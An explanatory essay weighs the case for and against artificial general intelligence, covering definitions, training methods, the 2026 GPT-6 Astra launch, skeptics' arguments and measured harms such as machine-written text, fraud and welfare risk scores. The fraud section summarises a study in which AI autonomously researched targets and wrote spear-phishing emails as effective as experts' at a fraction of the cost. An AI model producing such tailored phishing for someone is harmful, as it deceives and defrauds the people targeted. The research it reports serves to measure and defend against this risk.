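# Will artificial general intelligence arrive? The case for incremental AI and the case that general machine intelligence is coming

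## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. The ambition is as old as the field of AI. The researchers who met at Dartmouth in the summer of 1956 hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. But for decades afterwards, each AI program did one thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023) gives the examples of MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed bacterial infections, and Deep Blue, which played chess. In the 1990s, when the field was struggling, a small group of researchers rallied around the term AGI. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that if you talked then about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase".

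Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, moved the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the fringe of the industry to its centre, and also split opinion. Some critics expect machine learning to produce useful but limited tools, such as low-cost text, better fraud detection and automated sorting of citizens by governments. Others argue that evolution produced general intelligence without a designer, so continued technical progress will sooner or later produce it in machines. The two sides often argue about different things, partly because "will AGI arrive?" can mean at least four different questions.

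### Four questions in one

The question of whether AGI will arrive involves four smaller ones. The first is whether any machine, built by any method, could have general intelligence. The second is whether the techniques that companies use today will lead to AGI. The third is when AGI might arrive, and the fourth is whether it would transform society.

People use separate terms to discuss AI's impact. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. Superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Some people expect it to result from an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI even faster. The singularity is the point at which such an explosion changes the world too fast for people to foresee or follow. A person can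 expect transformative AI while rejecting the idea of a singularity.

The answers to the four questions depend on each other less than the debate suggests. A "no" on possibility settles method and timing, but few of the other answers determine one another. A "no" on method leaves timing open, since someone might find a better method next year. And a philosopher who is certain that no machine will ever think can still expect a large number of bounded tools to remake the economy together. Bounded tools are systems that are useful for certain tasks, are directed by people, and do not grow into a general substitute for human thought.

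| Skeptic's position | Is AGI possible? | Do current methods lead to it? | Is it near? | Would it transform society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine can have general intelligence | No | No | No | Open, since lesser tools might |
| Current methods lack something essential | Yes | No | Usually no | Often yes |
| Machine learning yields only bounded tools | Open | No | No | Only in limited ways |
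| AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies | Usually yes | Open | Open | Not quickly |

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, belongs in the second row. He accepts that neural networks may form part of an AGI but thinks it will also need machinery for manipulating explicit symbols. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that AGI had already arrived, Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, described their claim as one of many premature ones going back to the 1960s, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently thought that computer vision could be solved in a summer.

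One group of critics doesn't fit in any row. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls the term a "vague signifier" whose definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the people who offer them. This objection is more about the word than about any machine. It is strong against a company that declares AGI without defining it, but much weaker against someone who predicts that software will do a specific job to a specific standard by a specific year, because that prediction doesn't depend on the word AGI.

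### How developers build a current system

"Current methods" refers to a recipe with three stages.

The first uses enormous quantities of text, such as web pages, books and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, in effect one very large formula containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For any stretch of tokens, the formula gives a probability for each token that might come next. Developers begin with random parameters, so the first guesses are worthless. After each guess, the training software computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The software then works out which way to change each parameter to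 make the penalty a little smaller, and moves each one a tiny step that way. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Developers call this stage pre-training. Rules of grammar and facts of geography end up in the parameters, in some form, without anyone writing them in, because they lower the penalty. A network that somehow stores the word Oslo can easily continue "The capital of Norway is", and a network that can do a sum can more easily predict the last line of its working. Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters with broadly the same method. Researchers measure the computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips at one site in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

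A model that has only been pre-trained just continues text. Given a question, it may continue with four more questions, as an exam paper would. So developers train it further, usually on sample conversations first and then by reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader may be a second model that imitates the preferences of human raters, which is largely how chatbots came to follow instructions. It may also be an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer matches the known one. Models trained with automatic checks have come to write out long chains of working before they answer, with large gains in mathematics and programming. The method is easiest to apply where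 a computer can check the result quickly. Much legal and managerial work can't be checked this way, which is why some people doubt that the gains will carry over.

In the last stage, developers train the model to write commands in a set format, and ordinary software carries them out, for example by running a search, executing code or clicking a button on a screen. The software adds the result to the model's input text, and the model writes the next command. A model that runs in this loop until a job is finished is called an agent, and the surrounding software is its harness. The model's parameters usually stay fixed throughout, so whatever the agent learns on the job exists only as text in its working notes and is lost when those notes are gone.

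### Generality and level of ability

Musser distinguishes generality, the range of tasks a system can take on, from level, how well it does them. The term AGI tends to combine the two. In Musser's examples, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it beats every human at long division and can do nothing else. The first large language models were barely articulate, but they were general, because they would attempt almost any request put to them in words.

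Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, base their case on generality alone. They describe a narrow system as one that performs a fixed set of tasks it was explicitly trained for. The language models of 2023 could already attempt nearly any information task that can be posed and answered in ordinary language, including tasks their designers had never thought of. They emphasize in-context learning most, in which a user describes a new task in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and the model performs it without further training. They concede that the models invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. They compare the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but that historians still count as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

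Whether the argument works depends on how much of general intelligence comes with language. Agüera y Arcas thinks that predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well requires knowledge of the world, and that a system that masters language gains an open-ended range of other abilities. But patients who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. He replies that language models show no such clean division between language and reasoning. That may be true, but it shows only that the models differ from brains and leaves open what they are missing. In a more recent commentary in *Nature*, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist side with him, holding that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

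Other definitions add conditions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems must work with a high degree of independence and do better than people at most paid work, which, read literally, includes plumbing and nursing. In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI instead refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops the requirements about work and autonomy.

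Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. A system missing even one would not qualify, but it doesn't have to outperform anyone or earn money. Goertzel, who told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point," uses the term in an older, looser sense. He and his fellow pioneers meant a machine that could think generally, and they expected it to pass human level and continue to superintelligence.

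GPT-6 Astra shows how far these definitions diverge. It easily meets Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, as did the chatbots of 2023, but it probably doesn't meet the charter's. OpenAI's own figures are the best evidence that it falls short. In November 2026 the company estimated how often its agents complete research and development tasks on their own. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives the October rate as 46% for tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks its researchers hand over. The rates are climbing fast, but few managers would call an employee highly autonomous if they needed help with more than half of their assignments of this length. These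 are also software tasks, which should suit the agents better than most work.

Hassabis would also deny that Astra is AGI, but for other reasons. In an April 2026 interview, he said that AI systems still lacked continuous learning from experience, dependable memory and consistent reasoning, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The lack of continuous learning follows directly from fixed parameters. Astra came out five months later and could in principle have closed some of these gaps, but in October Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reported that he still placed AGI two to three years away. Goertzel has tried Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacks a creative spark. That is a high bar for a usage that was supposed to treat human level as arbitrary,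 and it suggests that even the people who coined the vocabulary do not apply it in one fixed way.

### The "AGI era"

The choice of definition became a public issue on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model might come to be seen as the arrival of AGI and ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios reported that he personally believed OpenAI had achieved AGI but left users to decide. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one of its founders thinks AGI is here* (2026) noted, however, that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI.

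A reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler (2026) quotes from the news site The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The contract was OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. According to Hanna and Bender, a leaked version had tied AGI to a system's capacity to generate $100 billion in profit. *The OpenAI Mission*, which Brockman and Sutskever wrote about three years after the company's founding, defined AGI as automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Measurement could show whether AGI had arrived under either of those definitions, but not under Brockman's newer description.

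OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has its own definition of AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called the result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Astra achieved the near-perfect score with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory, and did markedly less well with the standard harness. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. Even a perfect result under those conditions would not have been enough to establish AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and much of the world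 has neither. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, took a similar view two weeks after the release, telling the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). But in the essay launching the DeepMind Institute, he, Hassabis and a colleague acknowledged that today's systems fail at some basic tasks and wrote that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon".

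OpenAI has since released a successor, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) presents as a model for customers' hardest projects. At the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's next class of models will be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026). A model could be that intelligent and still forget by the next day what a user had taught it, which by Hassabis's definition would be enough to keep it from being AGI.

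## The argument that machine learning produces only bounded tools

For one group of critics, it makes little difference which definition of AGI the next model meets. They expect machine learning to go on producing bounded tools, whatever companies call them. Their reasoning comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machine learning imitates and classifies. It finds patterns in data that people made and reproduces them.
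2. What sells is cheap replacement of paid labour, so that is what companies will build.
3. The people who predict a singularity gain from the prediction.
4. Earlier predictions of thinking machines failed.
5. So the world should expect more tools of the same kind, many of them harmful.

The programmer Drew DeVault (2023), in *AI crap*, thinks that AI is a bubble, but that the technology will outlast it and the world will "probably be crappier, not better". He expects product reviews that nobody can trust, internet providers that never put a human on the phone, and social media accounts that are filled with machine-made content and sold in bulk. He also points to police, courts and armies, which already use such tools on people.

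Maciej Cegłowski, another programmer, had attacked the idea of a singularity seven years earlier in a talk at a Zagreb web conference, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still recommending it to readers this June. Cegłowski accepts that thinking minds exist, that most of us find it easy to believe they arise from ordinary physics, and that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. But he doubts that a machine would race past us and take over. He points out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to get rid of the emus in the 1930s. He adds that a young mind needs years of contact with the world, and that a machine would have to get that contact at the pace of the people around it.

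These are decent reasons to doubt a sudden takeover but much weaker reasons to doubt AGI. A machine that was no better than Hawking at moving a cat could still do the full range of human intellectual work.

### Does machine learning only imitate?

DeVault's technical premise is out of date because it describes the language models of 2023. He called them a pretty good advance over Markov chains, simple programs that choose each word by looking at the last few, and he expected mediocre programmers to use them for trivial code. By OpenAI's own figures, its agents now do much harder work. DeVault could still be right about where the technology ends up.

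In a 2016 talk, Cegłowski said AI was succeeding because engineers poured huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks. A trained network, he said, had no obvious part that anyone could adjust to make it smarter, so the only way to improve it was to retrain it on more data. This described the next several years well. Developers did retrain networks on more data, but the method produced more progress than his talk suggested it would.

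In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) states the imitation premise more carefully. He says that a language model is a probability model of sequences of symbols, and that training pushes it to reproduce the distribution of the text it learns from. The penalty used in pre-training has this effect because its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that in some context the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" the other 30%. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of about 0.61. A model that gives it 0.9 has an average penalty of about 0.76, because the penalty is 2.30 each time the word is "no". On Shalizi's view, a prompt just narrows the distribution. Telling a model to be an agent produces the sort of text that tends to follow a description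 of an agent, and he insists that this isn't the same as having an agent.

Imitation in this sense can still require a lot, because some text is hard to predict without working out what it is about. A bigger problem for the premise is that imitation describes only pre-training well, and developers don't stop there. Suppose one in a hundred of a model's attempts at a proof is correct. Matching the distribution would keep the success rate at one in a hundred, but training by reward raises the probability of correct attempts, even if they were rare at first. Shalizi acknowledges in a note that developers can aim for a different distribution and that training on human ratings does this to some extent.

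### Large models as a cultural technology

Shalizi also co-wrote the most scholarly version of the argument, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. They think it is a mistake to see large models as intelligent agents at all, and compare them to print, markets and bureaucracies, which are all ways for people to use what other people know.

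Farrell and colleagues' clearest example is a market price, which compresses many facts about who has what, and who wants it, into one number. A buyer can act on that number without knowing any of the facts. A government statistic does something similar for a population. Both lose detail that nobody can recover. Farrell and colleagues say that a large model does this to written and pictured culture. A person who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. The comparison implies that models should be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones, so heavy use of them might make culture more uniform.

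In their account, agents are different because they perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and come up with new goals. Scaling won't turn a large model into an agent, but the four authors see no reason in principle why some artificial system couldn't become one, since brains can do these things. They also don't think that a cultural technology has to be a minor one, so tools that are bounded in kind might still have unbounded effects on society. Print helped bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. A follow-up, *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), even says that the Singularity began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution. This view of AI is very different from DeVault's crappy robots.

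The comparison with print and markets is illuminating and probably explains a good deal about how chatbots behave, but it doesn't settle what the models can do. Shalizi jokes that fearing a language model makes as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. Unlike a card catalogue, though, a language model can write commands that other software carries out. When a model runs inside a harness, the text it produces to continue a description of a competent agent can include the commands that do the agent's job. If the job gets done, it matters little to the employer whether the machine had beliefs and desires. The remaining disagreement is about whether such a system can handle things unlike anything in its training, which people can test without first deciding what kind of thing the system is.

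Cegłowski makes a related argument that intelligence lies in a whole civilisation rather than in any single mind. Intel's best chip designers, he says, would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on a desert island. This counts against the idea of a genius machine working alone in a basement. It seems to count less against a language model, which starts with much of what civilisation has written and can use the rest of the economy as any company does.

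Farrell and Shalizi's best case for a lasting limit comes from government. During the Second World War, the US War Production Board had to weigh military goals against civilian needs. Optimising software needs a single score to maximise, and no agreed score combines the two. Officials face choices like this at every level of a bureaucracy, so Farrell and Shalizi reject the idea that AGI could simply replace it. This is a good argument against the view that a clever enough machine would make politics unnecessary. But human officials have no such score either. A machine that muddled through as well as they do would be doing their intellectual work, though the public could still reasonably object to its holding the job.

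### Cheap labour and interested prophets

A numerical example illustrates the premise about what sells. Suppose a clerk costs a firm $50,000 a year and a program costs $5,000. The firm saves money by switching as long as the program's extra mistakes cost it less than $45,000. This calculation includes only the firm's own costs, so if the mistakes mostly waste customers' time, the firm can profit by giving everyone worse service, which is roughly the future DeVault describes.

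But the same calculation also favours better tools. A program that made fewer mistakes could replace higher-paid people, and one that could do any office job would be worth more than all the narrow ones together. DeVault reports that AI companies privately promise to cut payrolls in half. AI that did this across the economy would be transformative by most standards, even if every program involved was dull. So the premise explains why poor tools spread, but gives no reason to think companies will stop at those.

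Several critics see self-interest in talk of AGI. DeVault believes that AI companies stoke fears of world-ending machines so that lawmakers will protect the industry from new competitors. Hanna and Bender think that talk of AGI lets powerful people neglect present problems. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who suggested that AI's climate emissions were no great worry because AGI would solve climate change. They also link such promises to the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House passed in 2025. Cegłowski considers belief in superintelligence a religion for people who think they have none, with a god, a devil, an approaching end and a need for money. He says that if strangers in robes give you convincing arguments that a UFO is on its way, you should still trust your sense that they are a cult.

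A motive to exaggerate makes a claim weaker evidence, but it does not show that the claim is false. If a company would announce that AGI was near whether or not it was, the announcement isn't evidence either way. Nor does everyone who predicts AGI have this motive. Even a critical essay in Prospect this autumn notes that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic this year with a similar warning. They could both be wrong, but it is hard to see them as promoting a product. Critics also have books and talks to sell, and that is not a reason to dismiss their arguments.

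A prediction can do harm whether or not it is true. Farrell and Shalizi recount that one of them asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US government, whether firing large numbers of experts would damage national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and most of those jobs would have to go anyway. Even someone who expects AGI should find that alarming. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to prophets of both doom and abundance because they tell people to surrender to something inevitable. Her point about politics is fair, but it isn't evidence about whether AGI will arrive.

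### The record of failure

Some researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting expected machines to think like humans within a couple of decades. They also considered chess a good sign of human-like intelligence, according to Prospect, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 through large amounts of calculation.

Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives a rough idea of how much seventy years of failure to build AGI should count. It assumes that the chance of success is the same every year and that, at the start, every value of that chance is equally likely. After 70 years without success, the probability of another 20 without success is 71 divided by 91, or 78%. That leaves a 22% chance of AGI within twenty years for someone who knows only that it hasn't happened yet. This figure shouldn't be given much weight, since the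 rule treats 1960 and 2026 as equally promising years. The record of failure should make people less confident that AGI will arrive, but it can't rule AGI out, because failed predictions precede any invention that takes a long time to arrive.

### The odds of living at a special time

The essayist Freddie deBoer draws a broader lesson from such failures. In *History is Long and There's Nothing Special About Now*, he complains that people always think their own era is the decisive one and keep being wrong. He turns this into an argument about probability in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, named after the principle in cosmology that humans have no privileged place in the universe. If humanity lasts 300,000 years and a long life lasts 100, one lifetime covers only a tiny fraction of human history, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most important part fell within it. DeBoer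 gives the fraction as 0.33%, but the correct figure is 0.033%, which makes the coincidence look ten times less likely and so strengthens his case.

Scott Alexander, one of the people deBoer criticises, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the argument only works for events that are equally likely in any year. Asteroid strikes fit that description, but the greatest playwright is more likely to be born when more people are alive. About 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now, a figure deBoer also gives. The present is therefore about 200 times as large a share of history when measured in people as when measured in years.

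Inventions are different again, since they depend on what people have already invented. Alexander suggests spreading them over economic growth, measured in logarithms so that each tripling counts the same. World output has roughly tripled in deBoer's lifetime, from $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion, which Alexander puts at about 20% of all growth so far. That share depends on the starting point. It implies an initial world economy of about half a trillion dollars, and starting from one a hundred times smaller would cut the share to 11%. DeBoer objects that progress has slowed since about 1970, and Alexander allows for this by using productivity instead, which gives him roughly 15%. He then notes that changes on the scale of farming or industry have happened twice, doubles the 15%, and arrives at a 30% chance of another in one lifetime. (Doubling slightly overcounts. The chance of at least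 one is 1 − 0.85², or 28%.)

The choice between these measures determines how much evidence a believer needs. To bring the odds up to even, the evidence must be more likely if the event is coming than if it isn't, by the factor in the last column of the table.

| If such events are spread evenly over | Chance in one lifetime | Strength of evidence needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.033% | About 3,000 times |
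| People born so far | 7% | About 13 times |
| Growth, for the single greatest invention | 15% | About 6 times |
| Growth, for a change like farming or industry | 30% | About 2.3 times |

The timing of past economic changes is strong evidence against using calendar years. By deBoer's own estimate, farming and civilisation have lasted only about 4% as long as the hunting and gathering before them, so both of the great economic changes fall in roughly the last 4% of the human past. If such changes happened at random times, the chance of both falling that late would be about 0.04 × 0.04, or one in 600.

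The 7% figure has its own weakness because it leaves out everyone not yet born. DeBoer assumes humanity will last another 50,000 years. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that would add 6.5 trillion people, and those alive today would make up about 0.12% of the total. This strengthens deBoer's case against the claim that ours is the most important time there will ever be. Alexander has the same difficulty with the end of the world. If it happened tomorrow, 7% of all humans would have lived to see it, but he admits that this is not the probability that it will happen, which he doesn't know how to calculate. A forecast of AGI doesn't depend on either claim. It requires only a large change in the next few decades, and larger ones could follow later.

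I don't put much faith in the 30% either, since it rests on two events and a productivity chart that Alexander says he eyeballed. But both men agree that evidence can override the starting odds. DeBoer asks for extraordinary evidence. Alexander gives the example of a baby who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward, and who should stop worrying about how few people are born in Los Angeles.

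DeBoer has since offered to bet Alexander that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029, an offer Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*. The terms are generous to deBoer. The conditions listed in *zeshen's shortform* include US unemployment of no more than 18% and output between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. DeBoer could win with 17% of American workers unemployed, a rate the country hasn't seen since the 1930s. A stricter condition is that no official occupational category may lose half its jobs. Zeshen, who otherwise takes deBoer's side, won't back that one because some categories are so small that one might well shrink that much anyway.

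## Automated writing, fraud and government sorting in practice

DeBoer's proposed bet wouldn't pay out until 2029, but researchers can already measure the uses of machine learning that DeVault and similar critics mention most: machine-written text, fraud and the automated sorting of citizens. The evidence is uneven. The main study of machine-written text covers hundreds of millions of documents, while a leading phishing experiment had 101 participants. The best evidence on government sorting comes from investigations of single systems.

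### Machine-written text

Chatbots use some words more often than people do, which makes it possible to estimate how much of a large collection of text they wrote, even though it is hard to tell whether they wrote any one paragraph. Suppose a word appears in 1% of the sentences that people write and 5% of the sentences that a chatbot writes. If it appears in 1.8% of the sentences in this year's press releases, a chatbot wrote about a fifth of all the sentences in those releases, because 1.8 is a fifth of the way from 1 to 5. A single word would be a poor guide because fashions change, so the method combines many words and finds the share of chatbot text that makes the observed word frequencies most probable.

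Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to four kinds of English-language documents in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. Their samples of human writing came from before ChatGPT, mostly from 2021. For samples of machine writing, they had a language model compress human documents into outlines and then expand the outlines. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a dissertation on the same research, describes this step. Because the two samples cover the same subjects, differences in wording should mostly reflect style.

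| Type of text | Estimated machine-written share | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases on Newswire | 23.8% | September 2024 |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | 16.5% | September 2024 |
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | 17.7% | August 2024 |
| Press releases by United Nations country teams | 13.7% | Third quarter of 2024 |
| LinkedIn job advertisements, all firms | 3–4% | October 2023 |
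| LinkedIn job advertisements, small firms founded after 2015 | 14.1% | October 2023 |

Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with a known share of machine text, and its estimates were slightly too high. When complaints contained no machine text, the method estimated 1.8%, and when the true share was 15%, it estimated 17.1%. Correcting for this would lower the figure for complaints to about 16% and for Newswire to about 21%.

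The method probably undercounts machine text more than it overcounts it. It misses text that somebody has edited heavily, or that a newer model has written in a more human style, so Liang and colleagues suggest reading their figures as a lower bound. This also makes the trend hard to interpret. The share of machine text in complaints jumped from almost nothing to 15.3% by August 2023 and then barely grew for a year. Perhaps most people who wanted to use a chatbot were already using one, or perhaps the newer models were harder to detect. The measurements stop in September 2024, before any of the models of the past two years, so they can't show which explanation is right.

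They also measure the quantity of machine-written text, whereas DeVault objected to its quality. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles and Horton that gives him some support. Employers who had a model write the first draft of a job advertisement received more applications but were less likely to hire anyone. The complaints to the regulator are more encouraging, because people who struggle with formal English can now write a fluent letter about their bank. The machine-written share of these complaints was 19.9% in areas with fewer university graduates, against 17.4% elsewhere.

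### Fraud

A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Fraudsters used to choose between sending one clumsy message to a million strangers for almost nothing and spear phishing, which means researching a single victim and writing something that person would believe. The research took so long that most people weren't worth targeting this way. Language models largely remove this obstacle, because they can look up a target and write a fluent message with personal details, in many languages, for a few cents.

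Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested this on 101 volunteers. They recruited mostly around universities, offered each person a $5 gift card or donation, and told the volunteers they would receive targeted marketing emails. A university ethics board reviewed the deception beforehand, and the researchers explained it to everyone afterwards. They randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups.

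| Group | What the volunteers received | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Ordinary spam, reworded until email programs accepted it | 12% |
| Human experts | One message about research jobs, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| Fully automated | A separate message for each person, researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Automated with human checks | The same, but a person could correct mistakes | 56% |

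The automated system found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets and researched the wrong person in 4% of cases. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four targets, it took about 34 minutes per target. If a fraudster's time is worth $20 an hour, that costs about $11 per target, compared with about four cents for each automated email. At a 54% click rate, each click costs $21 by hand and seven cents by machine.

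Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind a result of 54% could easily be almost 20 points higher or lower. The gap between the automated emails and ordinary spam is too wide to be luck, but the tie with the human experts is much less certain. The comparison was also a little unfair to the experts, who wrote one email for 25 people while the AI system wrote one for each person. A click is only the first step in a fraud, so these rates do not measure how many people would have lost money.

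Still, the models seem to have improved quickly. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, while 69% to 79% clicked on emails that people had designed using an established set of rules for deceiving readers. The two experiments used different people and messages, so the comparison is rough. General-purpose models wrote the machine-made emails in both, so when AI companies release a better model, fraudsters can use it without inventing anything.

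Voice models do something similar for phone calls. Given a recording of someone's voice, they can produce new speech in that voice, so a caller can pretend to be a relative without being good at impressions. The FBI lists voice clones among the ways scammers use AI, along with fake social media profiles and identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

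The same FBI report, which covers 2025, is the first to count AI-linked losses separately. People filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and reported losing more than $893 million, according to PPC Land. That was about 4% of the $20.877 billion in losses from all internet crime. Most of the AI-linked losses came from investment scams. Victims of these scams lost $8.6 billion in total, and the FBI tied $632 million of that to AI, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

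These numbers do not yet show AI transforming fraud. Total losses rose by 26% in a year, or about $4.3 billion. Even if none of the AI-linked crimes would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of that rise. The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low. They probably are, because victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote a well-written email. Some victims may also blame AI when no AI was involved. There is no earlier count for comparison, so it will take at least another year to see a trend.

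Language models can also help to catch fraud. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, to rate how suspicious 381 emails were. It detected 97% of the 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. However, 18 emails are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 18, and few offices would tolerate a filter that hid that much of their real mail. Most email is legitimate, so a filter's usefulness depends heavily on how rarely it raises false alarms. False alarms are more serious when a government filters people.

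### How a risk score works

A risk score is a number calculated from facts about a person. To build one, an agency collects past cases whose outcomes it knows, such as benefit claims that investigators have already checked, and records certain facts about each claimant. Software measures how strongly each fact was associated with a bad outcome and uses those patterns to score every new claimant. The agency chooses a threshold, and its staff look more closely at everyone who scores above it.

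Agencies were sorting people this way long before modern AI. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a 1928 report by Ernest Burgess on the factors that determined success or failure on parole in Illinois. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Dutch cities began using a "Fraud Scorecard" more than 20 years ago, which rated welfare applicants by crude factors such as education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. Machine learning can find more complicated patterns than a scorecard, but the reasoning is the same. A fixed rule, such as rejecting every unsigned form, is simpler still and involves no prediction.

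When few people commit fraud, even an accurate model can flag mostly innocent people. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes welfare recipients, put the share of fraudulent welfare applications at around 3%. At that rate, 10,000 applications would include 300 fraudulent ones and 9,700 honest ones. If a model flagged 90% of the fraudulent applications and 10% of the honest ones, it would flag 270 fraudulent applications and 970 honest ones, so 78% of the flagged applications would be honest.

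The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 30% of applications were fraudulent, the same model would flag 2,700 fraudulent applicants and 700 honest ones, so 21% of the suspects would be innocent. With fraud at 3%, the city would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to about 2.8% to be right about half of its suspects. The same arithmetic applies to a human caseworker who makes mistakes at these rates.

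### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The harm from a false alarm depends on what officials do next, and in the Netherlands their response ruined families. From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors. The model updated itself using new cases and used Dutch citizenship as an input, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Applicants without it received higher risk scores. Officials suspended the benefits of parents the model selected and then investigated them, but couldn't see why any particular parent had scored highly.

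Parents who had forgotten a signature or made a payment late had to return large sums immediately. The authorities had to recover enough money to cover their fraud detection costs, which encouraged them to seize money whether or not an accusation was correct. Some families lost their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

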